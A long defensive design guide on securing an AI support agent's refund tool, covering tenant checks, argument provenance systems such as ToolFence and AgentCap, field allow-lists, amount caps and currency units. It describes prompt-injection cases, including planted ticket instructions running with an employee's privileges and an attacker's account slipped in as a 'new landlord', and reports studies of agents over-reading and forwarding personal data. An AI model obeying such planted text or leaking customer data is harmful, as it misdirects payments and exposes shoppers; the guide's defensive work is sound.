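The refund for the missing parcel is above $100, so it waits for approval, and the shopper may have logged out by the time someone approves it. A background job then makes the payment without a session. When the shopper requests the refund and the ownership check passes, the platform should save the shop, customer and order with the pending refund. The job should repeat the check before paying, since the order may have changed. If the saved record has no shop, the job should stop. It must not use a default shop or the previous job's shop.

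Some jobs start without a shopper's request, such as a nightly run that refunds parcels the courier has reported lost. The platform can start a separate job for each shop, with a credential for that shop only. A single run with access to every shop could issue a refund from the wrong shop's account.

A shared cache, which stores recent query results for reuse, can return the wrong order even when the database query is correct. If each shop numbers its own orders, shop_417 and shop_902 can both have an order 1001. If the cache stores orders under their number alone and already holds shop_902's order, a lookup from shop_417 returns the price and card from shop_902's order, and the query with the tenant condition never runs. Including the shop and the customer in the cache key prevents this. For a payment, the platform should also skip the cache and read the order from the database, because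 a wrong refund is worse than a slightly slower one.

When an employee supports several shops, their login establishes who they are and which shops they may serve, but not which shop they are serving now. The employee should select the shop in the interface, and the platform should then open a session and issue a credential for that shop alone. The platform shouldn't take the shop from the order, because the tenant check would then compare the order's shop with itself and always pass. Switching shops should also start a new conversation with the agent, so that text from a shop_902 ticket isn't still in the model's context when it handles a refund at shop_417.

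In staff sessions, instructions in an outsider's text can run with an employee's privileges. Willison (2025) relays a demonstration by Cato's security researchers against the agent connector of Atlassian, a software company. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee used an AI action on the ticket, the instructions ran with the employee's privileges and could put internal data into the outsider's ticket. If the agent had a refund tool, a ticket like that could trigger refunds from any shop the employee serves. Restricting the session to one shop limits the refunds to that shop, and restricting the agent to the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket limits them further.

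### Where the money may go

For refunds, the strictest rule is to return money only to the original payment method. The platform removes the destination field from the tool, and after the ownership check, code reads the card from the order's payment record, so planted text can't redirect the refund. The rule doesn't prevent refunds that the shop doesn't owe, but the money at least returns to the card that paid. It also fails when the shopper has closed that card. Those cases should go to an employee who can confirm the new details, because giving the agent a destination field for them would let planted text redirect refunds again.

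Some payments, such as a platform's payments to couriers, have no earlier payment to reverse. For these, the platform can keep a list of payee accounts that someone has checked before the agent can use them. The list blocks payments to unlisted accounts, but it can't by itself prevent a mix-up between payees. If the agent pays 40 couriers and the code checks only that the account is on the list, one courier's invoice can be paid into any of the other 39 accounts. The code should look up the account registered to the courier named on the invoice and pay only that one. The agent must not be able to add accounts to the list, for the same reason that it must not save a new card to a customer's profile and then send a refund there.

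Neither rule helps with a payee that nobody could have listed in advance. For example, a user might ask a personal assistant to pay a company they have never paid, using the bill in a particular file. A rule on provenance, the record of where an argument value came from, can cover this case. It would accept the account number in that file and refuse one that appeared only in an email, even if both numbers were valid.

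### How ToolFence traces an argument to its source

A system built on this idea comes from Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*. They are concerned with what they call within-tool hijacking, in which an attacker leaves the agent's choice of tool alone and changes a sensitive argument such as the recipient. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate language model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan that lists the permitted calls, how often the agent may make each one, and a binding for every parameter. The binding determines where the value may come from. The table applies the three kinds of binding to issue_refund:

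| Binding | Values the check accepts | Possible use in issue_refund |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The exact value in the user's authenticated request, or in a trusted record fixed before the run | destination, from the payment record |
| Derived | A value that a named tool returned in this session, in a specified field | order_id, from a lookup of the shopper's own orders |
| Free | Any value | reason |

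When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares the arguments with the bindings and checks how many uses remain. In one of the paper's examples, the user has authorized a single payment of $100 to BillPay, but planted text leads the agent to propose paying $100 to Mallory. The code refuses the call because the recipient differs from the attested one, even though the tool and amount match. It would also refuse a second payment to BillPay, because the plan allows only one. If a value must come from a lookup that hasn't run yet, the code also refuses the call.

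The bindings suit identifiers better than calculated amounts. If the shop's policy allows half the price back, the correct refund on the $180 order is $90, which may not appear in any record. A derived binding would then reject the correct amount, so the amount needs a range. Tracing each value separately also doesn't prove that the values belong together. If the agent has looked up two of the shopper's orders, it could combine the order number from one with the card from the other, and both values would still come from an approved source. The ownership lookup avoids this by reading the card from the order it has just verified.

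ToolFence checks calls without a language model, but a language model writes the plan that the check enforces. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this. Planted text can't reach the model while it writes the plan, though the model can still misread the request or name the wrong source. If the agent later proposes a call that isn't in the plan, another instance of the same model decides whether to add it. That instance sees which kinds of source the arguments require but not the arguments' values, which the code checks afterwards. Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no part of a policy come from a model's output would rule out this design. An assistant that takes open-ended requests may have little alternative, since no operator can write a plan for each request in advance. A refund tool has the same seven parameters every time, so the platform can write its bindings once by hand.

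Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, 21.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with ToolFence. ToolFence lowered the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking from 66.3% to 64.3%, but raised the share completed under attack from 55.2% to 62.1%, because the agent was no longer diverted from its work. Two other defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also stopped every attack, but with them the agent completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking (43.1% and 61.2% respectively).

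The zero is only limited evidence about payee checks. Of the 609 AgentDojo attacks that the researchers could classify, 524 needed a tool that the user's task did not, so a check on tool names could in principle have caught them. The other 85 used only tools that the task already used. ToolFence kept attack success near zero in both groups, whereas a defence that only filtered tools was noticeably weaker against the second group.

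Better evidence for checking arguments comes from a test of ToolFence with only the bindings removed. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, 45.4% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded with no defence, 24.0% with ToolFence minus its bindings, and 5.1% with the full system. So restricting the tools stopped about half of the successful attacks, and checking the arguments stopped most of the rest. Task completion under attack was almost the same with and without the bindings. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed the attack success rate, but it cut task completion from 44.3% to 35.8%, because the original plans often left out necessary steps.

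Attacks that unfold over many steps still sometimes succeed against ToolFence. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. The attackers spread their instructions over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission.

A failure that matters more for refunds occurred in a test of 285 unauthorized calls, where the complete set of checks wrongly accepted five, all from one banking task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", and the provenance check accepted the number because it came from the approved source. This could happen every day at a support desk, because ToolFence treats the user's request as authoritative, and there the user is a shopper, who isn't entitled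 to choose where a refund goes. The platform has to bind the destination to the payment record, because if it used the shopper's request instead, anyone could name a new card in the chat and pass the check.

### Rules written by people and labels written by models

AgentCap, the system with the signed tokens, also checks where values come from, but people write its policy. They mark sensitive parameters, such as a payment's recipient, as bound_params. They also choose which sources to trust, typically the user's task and selected fields from the application's records, and mark free text from tools and documents as untrusted. AgentCap records the values from each source and refuses a bound argument if its value appears only in untrusted content. It still accepts an account number that appears in both a planted message and the user's request.

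AgentCap's provenance rule is looser than a ToolFence binding to one named field. Suppose the platform marks both the customer's saved cards and the order's payment record as trusted. The provenance rule would accept any saved card as the destination, while a binding to the payment record would accept only the card used for the order. But the looser rule blocks fewer legitimate calls whose arguments nobody anticipated.

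Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the tool descriptions and the legitimate tasks, and froze them before testing. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o. Completion of attack-free tasks dropped by 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues used a different set of attacks, so the results don't establish which of the two systems is better. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also compared AgentCap with Progent, in which the agent's own model generates the policy at run time. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 78.35% of attack-free tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent, whose generated policies often refused legitimate values they didn't cover. AgentCap and Progent differ in other ways, but the result gives some support for writing the rules by hand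 where the tools are few and stable.

Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy had not bound, or brought in the attacker's value through a field that nobody had labelled. An operator could likewise fail to label a field such as the delivery note on an order. The note sits in the shop's own database, next to the price and the card, but the shopper wrote it. An operator who trusts the whole order record will trust a card number in that note as much as the one in the payment field.

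Labelling can also happen while the agent runs. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model extracts facts that depend on the meaning of text, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and fixed rules then decide whether to allow the call. This can handle values that the agent has reworded or combined, which exact matching would miss. But the rules depend on the model's labels, so if planted text leads the model to label an attacker's card as one the customer supplied, the rules will treat it that way.

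## Choosing which data fields a tool may accept and return

An ownership check determines whose record the agent may use, but not which parts of it. The record for cust_2093 might hold a name, an email address, an account status, a bank account and a payment card. The agent needs very little of this to refund a missing parcel. If a lookup tool returns the whole record, the agent can repeat the card number in a reply. If an update tool accepts every field, planted text can lead the agent to change the bank account.

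The platform needs input rules to limit the fields the agent can set and separate output rules to limit the fields it can read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the arguments an agent sends from the data that returns to the model, and applies least privilege (giving a program only the access its task requires) to each. For example, an agent that tells shoppers where a parcel is going needs to read the delivery address but doesn't need to change it.

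### The same fault in web APIs

OWASP's 2023 list of API risks calls this fault broken object property level authorization (API3:2023), where a property is a single field of a record. According to release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, the 2023 edition merged two older entries, mass assignment and excessive data exposure, because both come from a failure to check access to individual properties.

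Mass assignment is an input problem. OWASP's *Mass Assignment Cheat Sheet* traces it to software frameworks that automatically copy request parameters into program objects, including parameters the developer never intended to accept. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses this to get credits without paying for them.

*API 03:2023* describes excessive data exposure, in which an API returns whole database records and relies on the client application to show users only what they need. An attacker can call the API directly and read the rest. In an agent, the model takes the place of the client. Even if the system prompt forbids mentioning the card number, the number is still in the model's context, and an attacker could use planted text to get the model to reveal it.

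A tool can correctly restrict which records a user sees and still return fields the user isn't allowed to see. Salesforce's secure-coding guide describes several modes for its automated workflows, including "system mode with sharing", which returns only records shared with the user but doesn't enforce field permissions. "User mode" enforces both the sharing rules and the field permissions. An agent tool built on the first mode would refuse to return a record that isn't shared with the user, but would still return a hidden field from a shared record.

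### Agents take and send more than they need

Models don't reliably limit themselves to the necessary fields. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 simulated tasks. The agent could complete every task without reading personal data outside its scope. In 218 cases, it could request either named fields or the whole record. For instance, an agent looking up two blood-sugar measurements could request `fields="glucose, hba1c"` or `fields="*"`, and the second request also returned the patient's national ID number and home address.

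Across all the tasks, agents read out-of-scope data in between 6.77% of cases (Llama 3.2 3B) and 51.95% (Claude Sonnet 4). Agents that completed more tasks tended to do so more often. These rates include other kinds of over-reading, such as opening an unrelated file, so they don't measure how often an agent asked for the whole record. A privacy instruction in the system prompt reduced the rate from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1. Newer models may do better, but the researchers recommend restricting the data outside the model, with tools that return only selected fields.

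*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday tasks that involved personal information. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. When the user wanted to email a manager to ask for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks. Explicit privacy instructions with examples lowered the share to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama. The tasks were few and the models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that the instructions didn't solve the problem.

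### One new field, two kinds of list

A field allow-list names the fields a tool may accept or return, and code refuses or removes everything else. A deny-list names the forbidden fields and lets everything else through. The difference appears when the record changes. Suppose that the invented platform's get_customer tool reads this record:

```json
{
  "name": "Dana Reyes",
  "email": "dana@example.com",
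  "account_status": "active",
  "bank_account": "acct_5520",
  "card": {
    "brand": "Visa",
    "last4": "7731",
    "number": "4000000000007731"
  }
}
```

Many platforms leave the full card number with the payment company, but the platform in this example stores it. To limit what a tool returns, the platform could use a deny-list that removes bank_account and card.number or an allow-list that keeps the other five values, and both would return the same data today. For the update_customer tool, the deny-list refuses changes to the account status, bank account and card, while the allow-list accepts only the name and email. If a developer later adds a tax_id field for invoices and nobody edits either policy, the deny-list will let the agent read and change that field, while the allow-list will block both.

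| Policy | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Read, deny-list | Returns the five values | Returns the five values and tax_id |
| Read, allow-list | Returns the five values | Returns the same five values |
| Write, deny-list | Accepts name and email | Accepts name, email and tax_id |
| Write, allow-list | Accepts name and email | Accepts name and email |

Under the deny-lists, the agent can read and overwrite every customer's tax number. If the new field were instead delivery_instructions, which the agent needs, an allow-list would hide it from the agent until someone updated the list. But staff would probably notice that the agent lacked the instructions, whereas the exposed tax number causes no error. The platform should therefore use allow-lists for customer and payment records.

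Not all products start from that default. Redpanda sells a gateway that filters data passing between agents and their tools. Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* (2026) documents a preview feature that passes unselected fields through unchanged unless the operator switches on an allow-list mode. StackOne, which connects agents to business software, lets administrators name fields to mask or protect. Its *Policies* (2026) describes these rules as restrictions on existing access, so a new tax_id field would remain readable unless a rule already covered it.

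### Nested, renamed and optional fields

Fields can contain other fields. If the allow-list keeps `card` as a whole, the full number comes with it, along with anything a developer later adds inside `card`. The list should name each inner field, as this Python version does:

```python
READABLE = {
    "name": True,
    "email": True,
    "account_status": True,
    "card": {"brand": True, "last4": True},
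}

def select_fields(record, allowed):
    kept = {}
    for field, rule in allowed.items():
        if field not in record:
            continue
        value = record[field]
        if isinstance(rule, dict):
            kept[field] = select_fields(value, rule)
        elif isinstance(value, (dict, list)):
            raise ValueError(field)
        else:
            kept[field] = value
    return kept
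```

The `ValueError` guards against changes in a field's structure. If a developer changes `email` from a single address to an object that also holds a recovery code, the function raises the error instead of returning the object.

A deny-list must cover every copy of a forbidden field. A rule against card.number misses the same number inside a list of past payments. Redpanda lets a mask or drop rule match a name at any depth, so `$..ssn` matches every field called ssn.

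Renaming a field also defeats a simple deny-list. If the card system renames `number` to `pan`, the rule against `number` no longer matches and the tool returns the card number. An allow-list drops `pan` because it isn't on the list. Redpanda's gateway protects against renaming by denying the call, by default, when a mask or drop rule matches nothing.

Optional fields complicate this protection. A customer without a bank account may have no bank_account field, so the strict rule would block every lookup of that customer. Redpanda therefore lets the operator mark a rule as safe when the field is absent. But if someone later renames bank_account, the rule will treat it as absent and the account number will get through. An allow-list avoids this trade-off because it works whether or not the sensitive field is present.

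StackOne also offers rules that use a language model to decide what a field contains. StackOne's *Agent Tool Policies* gives the example of a rule that hides pay whether a system calls the field `salary`, `compensation` or `base_rate`. Such rules can catch field names that nobody anticipated, but the model can misjudge a field, so they should supplement the list.

### Refusing, dropping or masking

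When an agent reads a record with one forbidden field, refusing the whole call would often block legitimate work. StackOne masks the field and returns the rest. Redpanda supports dropping and several kinds of masking, which leave the agent with different information about the card number:

| Treatment | What the agent receives | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | No field | Use the rest of the record |
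| Redact | `[REDACTED]` | See that a number exists |
| Partial mask | `*7731` | Tell the shopper which card received the refund |
| Hash | A code that is the same whenever the number is the same | Tell whether two orders used the same card |
| Refuse the call | An error | Nothing with this record |

The partial mask is enough for the support agent. Dropping the whole card object could lead the model to tell a shopper that no card is on file.

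Masked values can overwrite real data if the agent writes them back. Suppose the agent reads a record with the email redacted, corrects the name and sends the whole record to update_customer. The tool would replace the customer's email with `[REDACTED]`. To prevent this, update_customer should accept only the fields that have changed and reject placeholder values.

The platform should refuse any write call that contains a forbidden field, because silently dropping the field may turn the call into a different request. For example, a shopper may ask for a $180 refund on a new card because the card they paid with has closed. The agent requests a refund to the new card, but a field rule drops the destination, so the refund service defaults to the closed card. The service reports success, and the agent tells the shopper that the money is on its way to the new card. Similarly, if the service treats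 a refund without an amount as a full refund, dropping the amount from a request to refund $90 of a $180 purchase makes the shop refund all $180.

StackOne follows this principle by refusing any request to write a field that an enforced rule forbids, such as a supplier's bank details, instead of continuing without the field. Redpanda's form lets operators drop fields from requests as well as responses, but operators should avoid dropping request fields on payment tools. Redpanda can also limit argument values. Its gateway adds the limits to the schema so that the agent sees them in advance, and it rejects any call that exceeds one with an error that names the argument.

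Flavio Copes considers the same choice for an ordinary invoice API. A customer sends a new label for an invoice and also tries to set `isPaid` to true. Ignoring the extra field would keep older client programs working, but Copes prefers to reject the request because that makes the mistake visible immediately. The error also helps an agent, which can remove the forbidden field if the shopper still wants the rest of the request, or pass the case to an employee.

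Changing a tool call without asking can make a task fail, as tests of Li and Xu's software, ToolMinimize, showed. ToolMinimize rewrites arguments before the tool receives them, for example by shortening a hospital's address to its city for a weather lookup. On 307 calls from live models, it reduced unnecessary disclosure by 81% to 92%, measured by adding up the unnecessary sensitive items in a call, weighted by their sensitivity and the trust in the recipient. But when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against mock services, four failed because ToolMinimize had removed addresses that the map tools needed. Rewriting a payment call is riskier than making the location in a weather query vaguer, because changing the payee or amount changes the payment itself.

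The treatment the operator chooses has to apply to the connection the agent actually uses. StackOne's rules don't cover API-key calls or sessions without a member's identity. StackOne also has a log-only mode, as does AWS's gateway. Redpanda shows a warning where the gateway saves rules but doesn't enforce them. The platform can test its setup by using the agent's own credentials to send an update with a forbidden field and to read a record that contains a known secret.

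### Free text

A field rule can remove card.number from a record, but not a card number that a shopper pasted into a support ticket. The reason field of issue_refund has the same weakness because the agent can put any text in it. If the platform sends the reason to the payment company, any personal details in that text leave the platform.

The platform can replace the free-text refund reason with a short list of codes, such as not_delivered, damaged and wrong_item. The agent can then choose a wrong code but can't include a phone number. An employee who needs more detail can read the conversation. Where free text is unavoidable, as in support tickets, a length limit helps a little, and a detector can look for personal data.

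In StackOne's benchmark of 247 field values, its detector scored 97.9% on a measure that combines missed and false detections, while Microsoft's Presidio scored 68.1%. On the 129 values without personal data, StackOne's detector wrongly flagged 3.1% and Presidio 48.8%. The test was small and StackOne ran it on the kind of data its product handles, so a platform should test both detectors on its own tickets. StackOne's detector covers email addresses, phone numbers, US social security numbers and card numbers, which leaves out many private details. Li and Xu point out that the name of a cancer hospital can imply a diagnosis without matching any pattern for personal data.

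Agents can also disguise data, deliberately or at an attacker's request. Li and Xu tried ten disguises on ToolMinimize, and it missed only the one that split a value across several fields. An agent could similarly put half a card number in the reason for one refund and the other half in the next, which is another argument for codes.

### Inference from permitted fields

Several permitted fields can together reveal a forbidden one. In a PrivacyPeek example, a retail agent needs only a customer's loyalty balance and delivery status but also reads the items they bought. Purchases of prenatal vitamins, maternity clothing and baby furniture suggest a pregnancy, although no field contains that word. In such cases, a follow-up question led the agents to disclose the sensitive conclusion 53.29% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues caution that this figure includes disclosures by agents that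 had not read the out-of-scope evidence.

The platform can reduce the risk by having code compute the answer and return only that. For the missing parcel, the tool can return `delivery_status: "lost"` and a refundable amount of 18000 cents, and keep the list of items out of the model's context.

Masking can also leave enough information to recover the original. If a tool returns the first six digits of a 16-digit card number, the last four, and a plain hash of the whole number, six digits remain unknown. Because card numbers include a check digit, only 100,000 combinations are possible. Anyone who can run code could hash them all and find the match. Redpanda's hash includes a secret value, which prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

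Combinations can also build up over several calls. In 13 tasks with more than one call, Li and Xu counted 17 sensitive items that appeared in multiple calls and could help a recipient link those calls. ToolMinimize reduced the count to five. An operator can review likely combinations in advance, but no list of fields can cover every inference, so it is safest to return few fields.

### Forwarding through another tool

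An agent may be allowed to read a value but not to send it to someone else. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asked it to email a payment date and amount to an auditing service. The lookup tool returned the whole transaction, and the agent emailed the card number and security code as well. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) observes that a data source and a sending tool can leak data when combined, even if each is harmless alone.

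Lin and colleagues looked for such combinations in a test environment derived from 6,675 real tools. They generated requests to trigger each chain of tools and used votes from several language models to determine which data the task required. Based on these votes, 57.07% of the chains exposed unnecessary data, and 65.42% of the transmitted fields were unnecessary. In a manually checked sample, about 97% of the fields flagged by the models were unnecessary. Because the requests were designed to trigger these chains, the rates don't show how often customers' data leaks in normal use.

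Keeping the value out of the first tool's output is the surest protection, but the platform can also restrict the second tool. For example, it can let the support agent email only the address on the shopper's account, using a template with slots for the order number, amount and last four card digits. In the email tool from *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a set of privacy tests for agents, the server sets the sender and the agent can't change it. The recipient and the body are separate fields, so a check can examine each directly.

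For messages without a template, StackOne can block a write to another system if its detector finds personal data. In one of its examples, a support agent can report a bug to the engineering team's tracker, but the customer's card number is blocked. Personal data that the detector doesn't recognize still gets through. A provenance rule could go further and stop any value in the customer's record from being sent elsewhere, though it might miss reworded values.

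## Capping a single payment

Once code supplies the shop, customer, currency and destination, the amount is the most important value the model still sets. An amount cap is the largest sum that one call may move. A fixed cap isn't enough for refunds, because each order also limits how much can be refunded.

### The rule and its parts

The amount in issue_refund must be a positive whole number of cents. It must not exceed the fixed cap, and it must not exceed the remaining balance, which is what the customer paid for the order minus what the shop has already refunded. If C is the cap, P the payment and R the earlier refunds, the amount a has to satisfy:

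0 < a ≤ min(C, P − R)

With a $200 cap, the agent can refund at most $180 on a $180 order, because the order's remaining balance is the smaller limit. If the shop has already refunded $60 for a missing part, the agent can refund at most $120. On a $500 order, the cap is the smaller limit, so one call can refund at most $200. Without the balance limit, the agent could refund $200 on a $20 order, and without the cap, one call could refund the full price of a $4,000 sofa.

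In Python, with the approval threshold included, the check might look like this:

```python
def check_amount(amount, order, limits_by_currency):
    if type(amount) is not int or amount <= 0:
        return deny("invalid amount")

    limits = limits_by_currency.get(order.currency)
    if limits is None:
        return deny("no limits for this currency")
    if amount > limits.cap:
        return deny("over the cap")

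    remaining = order.paid - order.refunded - order.pending
    if amount > remaining:
        return deny("over the remaining balance")

    if amount > limits.review_above:
        return ask_a_person()
    return allow()
```

For the $180 order, amounts on either side of each limit give these results:

| Amount in cents | No earlier refund | After a $60 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 10000 | Allow | Allow |
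| 12000 | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| 12001 | Ask a person | Deny: balance |
| 18001 | Deny: balance | Deny: balance |
| 20001 | Deny: cap | Deny: cap |

The code also subtracts pending refunds, because a $100 refund still waiting for approval will reduce the balance if it is approved. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, Stripe also returns an error when a request exceeds what is left on the charge. But Stripe has no record of store credit or a bank transfer that the shop gave for the same order, so the platform has to subtract those from its own balance.

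The balance can also be out of date when the check reads it. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes a merchant who wants to refund one $25 item from a $100 order, accidentally sends the request twice, and refunds $50. The server would reject a second full refund, but it processes both partial ones. Wix therefore lets the caller include its figure for the amount already refunded, so that the server can reject the request if that figure is out of date. The invented platform can lock the order while it checks the balance and records the refund. Otherwise it could check two $100 refunds against the same remaining $180 and approve both.

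### Values that get past a comparison

If a developer writes only `if amount > 20000: deny`, a refund of −5000 cents passes because it is less than 20000. chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), a hands-on test of Amazon's gateway, found that a rule permitting refunds under $1,000 also permitted one of −$100. The refund function in that test was a stand-in that moved no money, and Stripe accepts only positive amounts, but an internal ledger may accept negative ones. If the platform recorded −$50 as refunded on the $180 order, the remaining balance would rise to $230.

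NaN, short for "not a number", is a value computers use for undefined results. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the developer's line doesn't refuse it. The early ScopeGate prototype made this mistake. Python's standard JSON parser accepts NaN, although the JSON standard doesn't allow it, so a tool call can contain it. Mellafe Zuvic's corrected check also refuses infinities and true and false, which Python would otherwise count as 1 and 0. Requiring a whole number by type, as the code above does, excludes all of these.

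ScopeGate's permitted range still includes zero, which can be risky because payment code often adds an optional field only when it has a value. In Python, `if amount:` treats zero as no value, so code using that check would send a refund request with no amount.

Several payment companies treat a refund request with no amount as a request for a full refund. PayPal's *Refund captured payment* specifies an empty request body for a full refund, and Primer's *Refund a payment* gives the remaining unrefunded sum as the default. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* also describes the amount as optional, with one needed only for a partial refund. Tools made for agents can follow the same convention. Glama's *create refund*, a directory entry for one such tool, describes an optional amount and a full refund if the model omits it.

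A check written as "if there is an amount, it must be at most $200" passes a call that has no amount. If the agent left out the amount when refunding part of the $4,000 sofa, the shop would pay back the full price, and nobody would review the payment. The platform should require the field or convert a missing amount into the remaining balance before any check runs. Either way, it should send the payment company an explicit figure.

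### Units and currencies

Payment companies generally take amounts in a currency's minor unit, which for dollars is the cent. If the model writes 180 for $180, the shopper receives $1.80, and an upper limit can't catch an amount that is too small. If the tool expects dollars and the model writes 18000, meaning cents, the shopper receives $18,000. A cap of 200 would stop that payment, but an operator who also assumed cents may have entered 20000, leaving only the balance check to stop it.

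Naming the parameter amount_cents makes the slip less likely. The platform can prevent it by letting the model choose the items and the share to refund, and having code calculate the amount. The shopper's confirmation should show the amount the payment code sent, so that the shopper can spot a mistaken $1.80 refund at once.

Not every currency has two decimal places. The yen has none and the Bahraini dinar has three, and payment companies don't always follow the international standard. Stripe's *Supported currencies* and Adyen's *Currency codes* require different integers for the same sum:

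| Sum | Sent to Stripe | Sent to Adyen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 US dollars | 1000 | 1000 |
| 10 yen | 10 | 10 |
| 10 Chilean pesos | 10 | 1000 |
| 10 Ugandan shillings | 1000 | 10 |
| 10 Bahraini dinars | Not listed | 10000 |

Tazapay's *Decimal Currencies* sets a third convention that gives every currency two decimals, so 100 yen becomes 10000 and Kuwaiti dinar amounts lose their third decimal.

Such differences have caused errors. A bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the bug tracker of the organisation behind Wikipedia, describes a donation of 10,400 Chilean pesos, about $10.50. The fundraising code treated the peso as having no decimals and sent Adyen 10400, which Adyen charged as 104 pesos. The developers then added exceptions for Adyen's conventions.

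With a refund, the error can also cost the shop money. If code that formats peso amounts for Adyen sends a 100-peso refund to Stripe as 10000, the customer gets 10,000 pesos back. Stripe's own limit wouldn't stop this if the original payment was 10,400 pesos.

One cap for all currencies doesn't work either. The number 20000 means $200 in dollars, a larger sum in pounds, and 20,000 pesos at Stripe, which is about $20 at the rate in the Wikimedia report. The platform should set a separate limit for each currency, choose the limit by the currency on the order record, and refuse any currency that has no limit. It should check amounts in one internal unit and convert them for each payment company in a single, well-tested function.

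### How AgentCore compares amounts

The Cedar rule shown earlier for Amazon's gateway compares the amount with 20000 using `<=`. That works only if the tool's schema declares the amount as an integer. AWS maps a JSON integer to Cedar's Long type, a whole number, and a JSON number to its Decimal type. Cedar's ordinary comparison signs accept only Longs. For a Decimal in dollars, the operator has to write:

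```
context.input.amount.greaterThan(decimal("0.0")) &&
context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("200.0"))
```

Comparing the two types causes an error. In chaosreload's test, where the schema declared the amount as a number, a refund of 500.0 went through but 500 caused an evaluation error. A model may write the amount either way, so a legitimate refund could fail because of its notation. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Decimals also hold at most four decimal places. Declaring the amount as an integer number of cents avoids both problems.

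Cedar ignores a rule that fails with an error, so the effect of an error depends on which rule contains the cap. If the cap is a condition of the permit rule, an error in that rule leaves the call denied. If a broad permit rule allows refunds and a separate forbid rule blocks large ones, an error in the forbid rule lets a large refund through. The test results don't include how AgentCore handles a type error in a forbid rule, so the platform should put the cap in the permit rule.

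The choice between a permit rule and a forbid rule also matters when the amount is missing. If the schema makes the field optional but the rule requires it, AWS recommends a test such as `context.input has amount`. With this test, a permit rule refuses a call that has no amount, but a forbid rule that blocks amounts above the cap does not apply to that call.

Operators also need to check a rule's exact boundaries. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule requires the amount to be below 500. The rule therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, and a negative amount satisfies it because it has no lower bound.

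### Allow, ask or deny

An approval threshold is the amount above which a person must approve a payment before it goes out. With a threshold of $100 and a cap of $200, the platform's agent can issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, a person must approve those above $100 and up to $200, and code blocks anything larger.

In the middle band, the platform saves the agent's proposed call, and approval releases exactly that call. No approval can release a call above $200, so the agent can't make a payment that large even if an approver clicks through without reading. If an employee agrees that the shop owes $450, they issue the refund under their own login.

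An ordinary Cedar rule can only allow or deny, so one way to handle the middle band is to split the tool. Xebia's *Cedar policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes separate tools for small, medium and large expenses, with Cedar rules that keep each tool within its range. The invented platform could offer one tool that pays refunds of up to $100 and another that only files a request for approval. If the model calls the first tool for $180, the rule denies the call, and the model can file a request instead.

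A platform can also require a recorded approval before each payment. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a transfer only if an approval finished within the last hour and no transfer has completed since, so each approval works once. In the example, a balance lookup stands in for the approval, and the rule doesn't compare amounts or payees. If a platform used the rule unchanged for refunds, an agent could use an approval for a $120 refund to issue a $190 refund on another order. The platform should add conditions that match the order and the amount, and it must not let the agent complete the approval step itself.

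### Why a call over the cap should fail

Refusing a payment above the cap is safer than reducing it to the cap. Suppose the cap is $200, the shop owes $90 on a $500 order, and the agent writes 90000 cents instead of 9000. If the code refuses the call, the agent sees the error and can correct it. If the code reduces the amount, the shop pays $200, which is $110 too much.

Reducing a correct amount to the cap also causes problems. If the shop owes $450 and the cap is $200, the shopper receives $200, but the agent, which asked for $450, may report that the full sum is on its way. An attacker could also receive the maximum by requesting any absurdly large amount, and the log would show ordinary $200 refunds instead of refusals.

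If the message refusing a $450 payment states only the $200 maximum, the agent may split the payment into three, which a per-payment cap can't detect. The message should direct the case to an employee. After a balance error, however, the message can safely state that $120 remains, because the shopper may be owed a smaller refund.

### The checks in refund-guard

PyPI's *refund-guard* documents an open-source library for Python and TypeScript that puts most of these checks in one place. The application loads the order and creates a refund function tied to it, and the model supplies only an amount and a reason. The library calls the payment company only if every check passes. With a $200 cap and a $100 review threshold, it would treat the $180 order as follows:

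| Check | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Already refunded | Any refund once the application has marked the order as refunded |
| Refund window | A refund on day 31, if the product's window is 30 days |
| Finite, positive amount | Zero or −$50 |
| Amount paid | $181 |
| Remaining balance | $121 after a $60 refund |
| Non-refundable product | Any refund on a final-sale item |
| Allowed reasons | A reason that isn't on the product's list |
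| Policy caps | Above $200, or above $100 without review |

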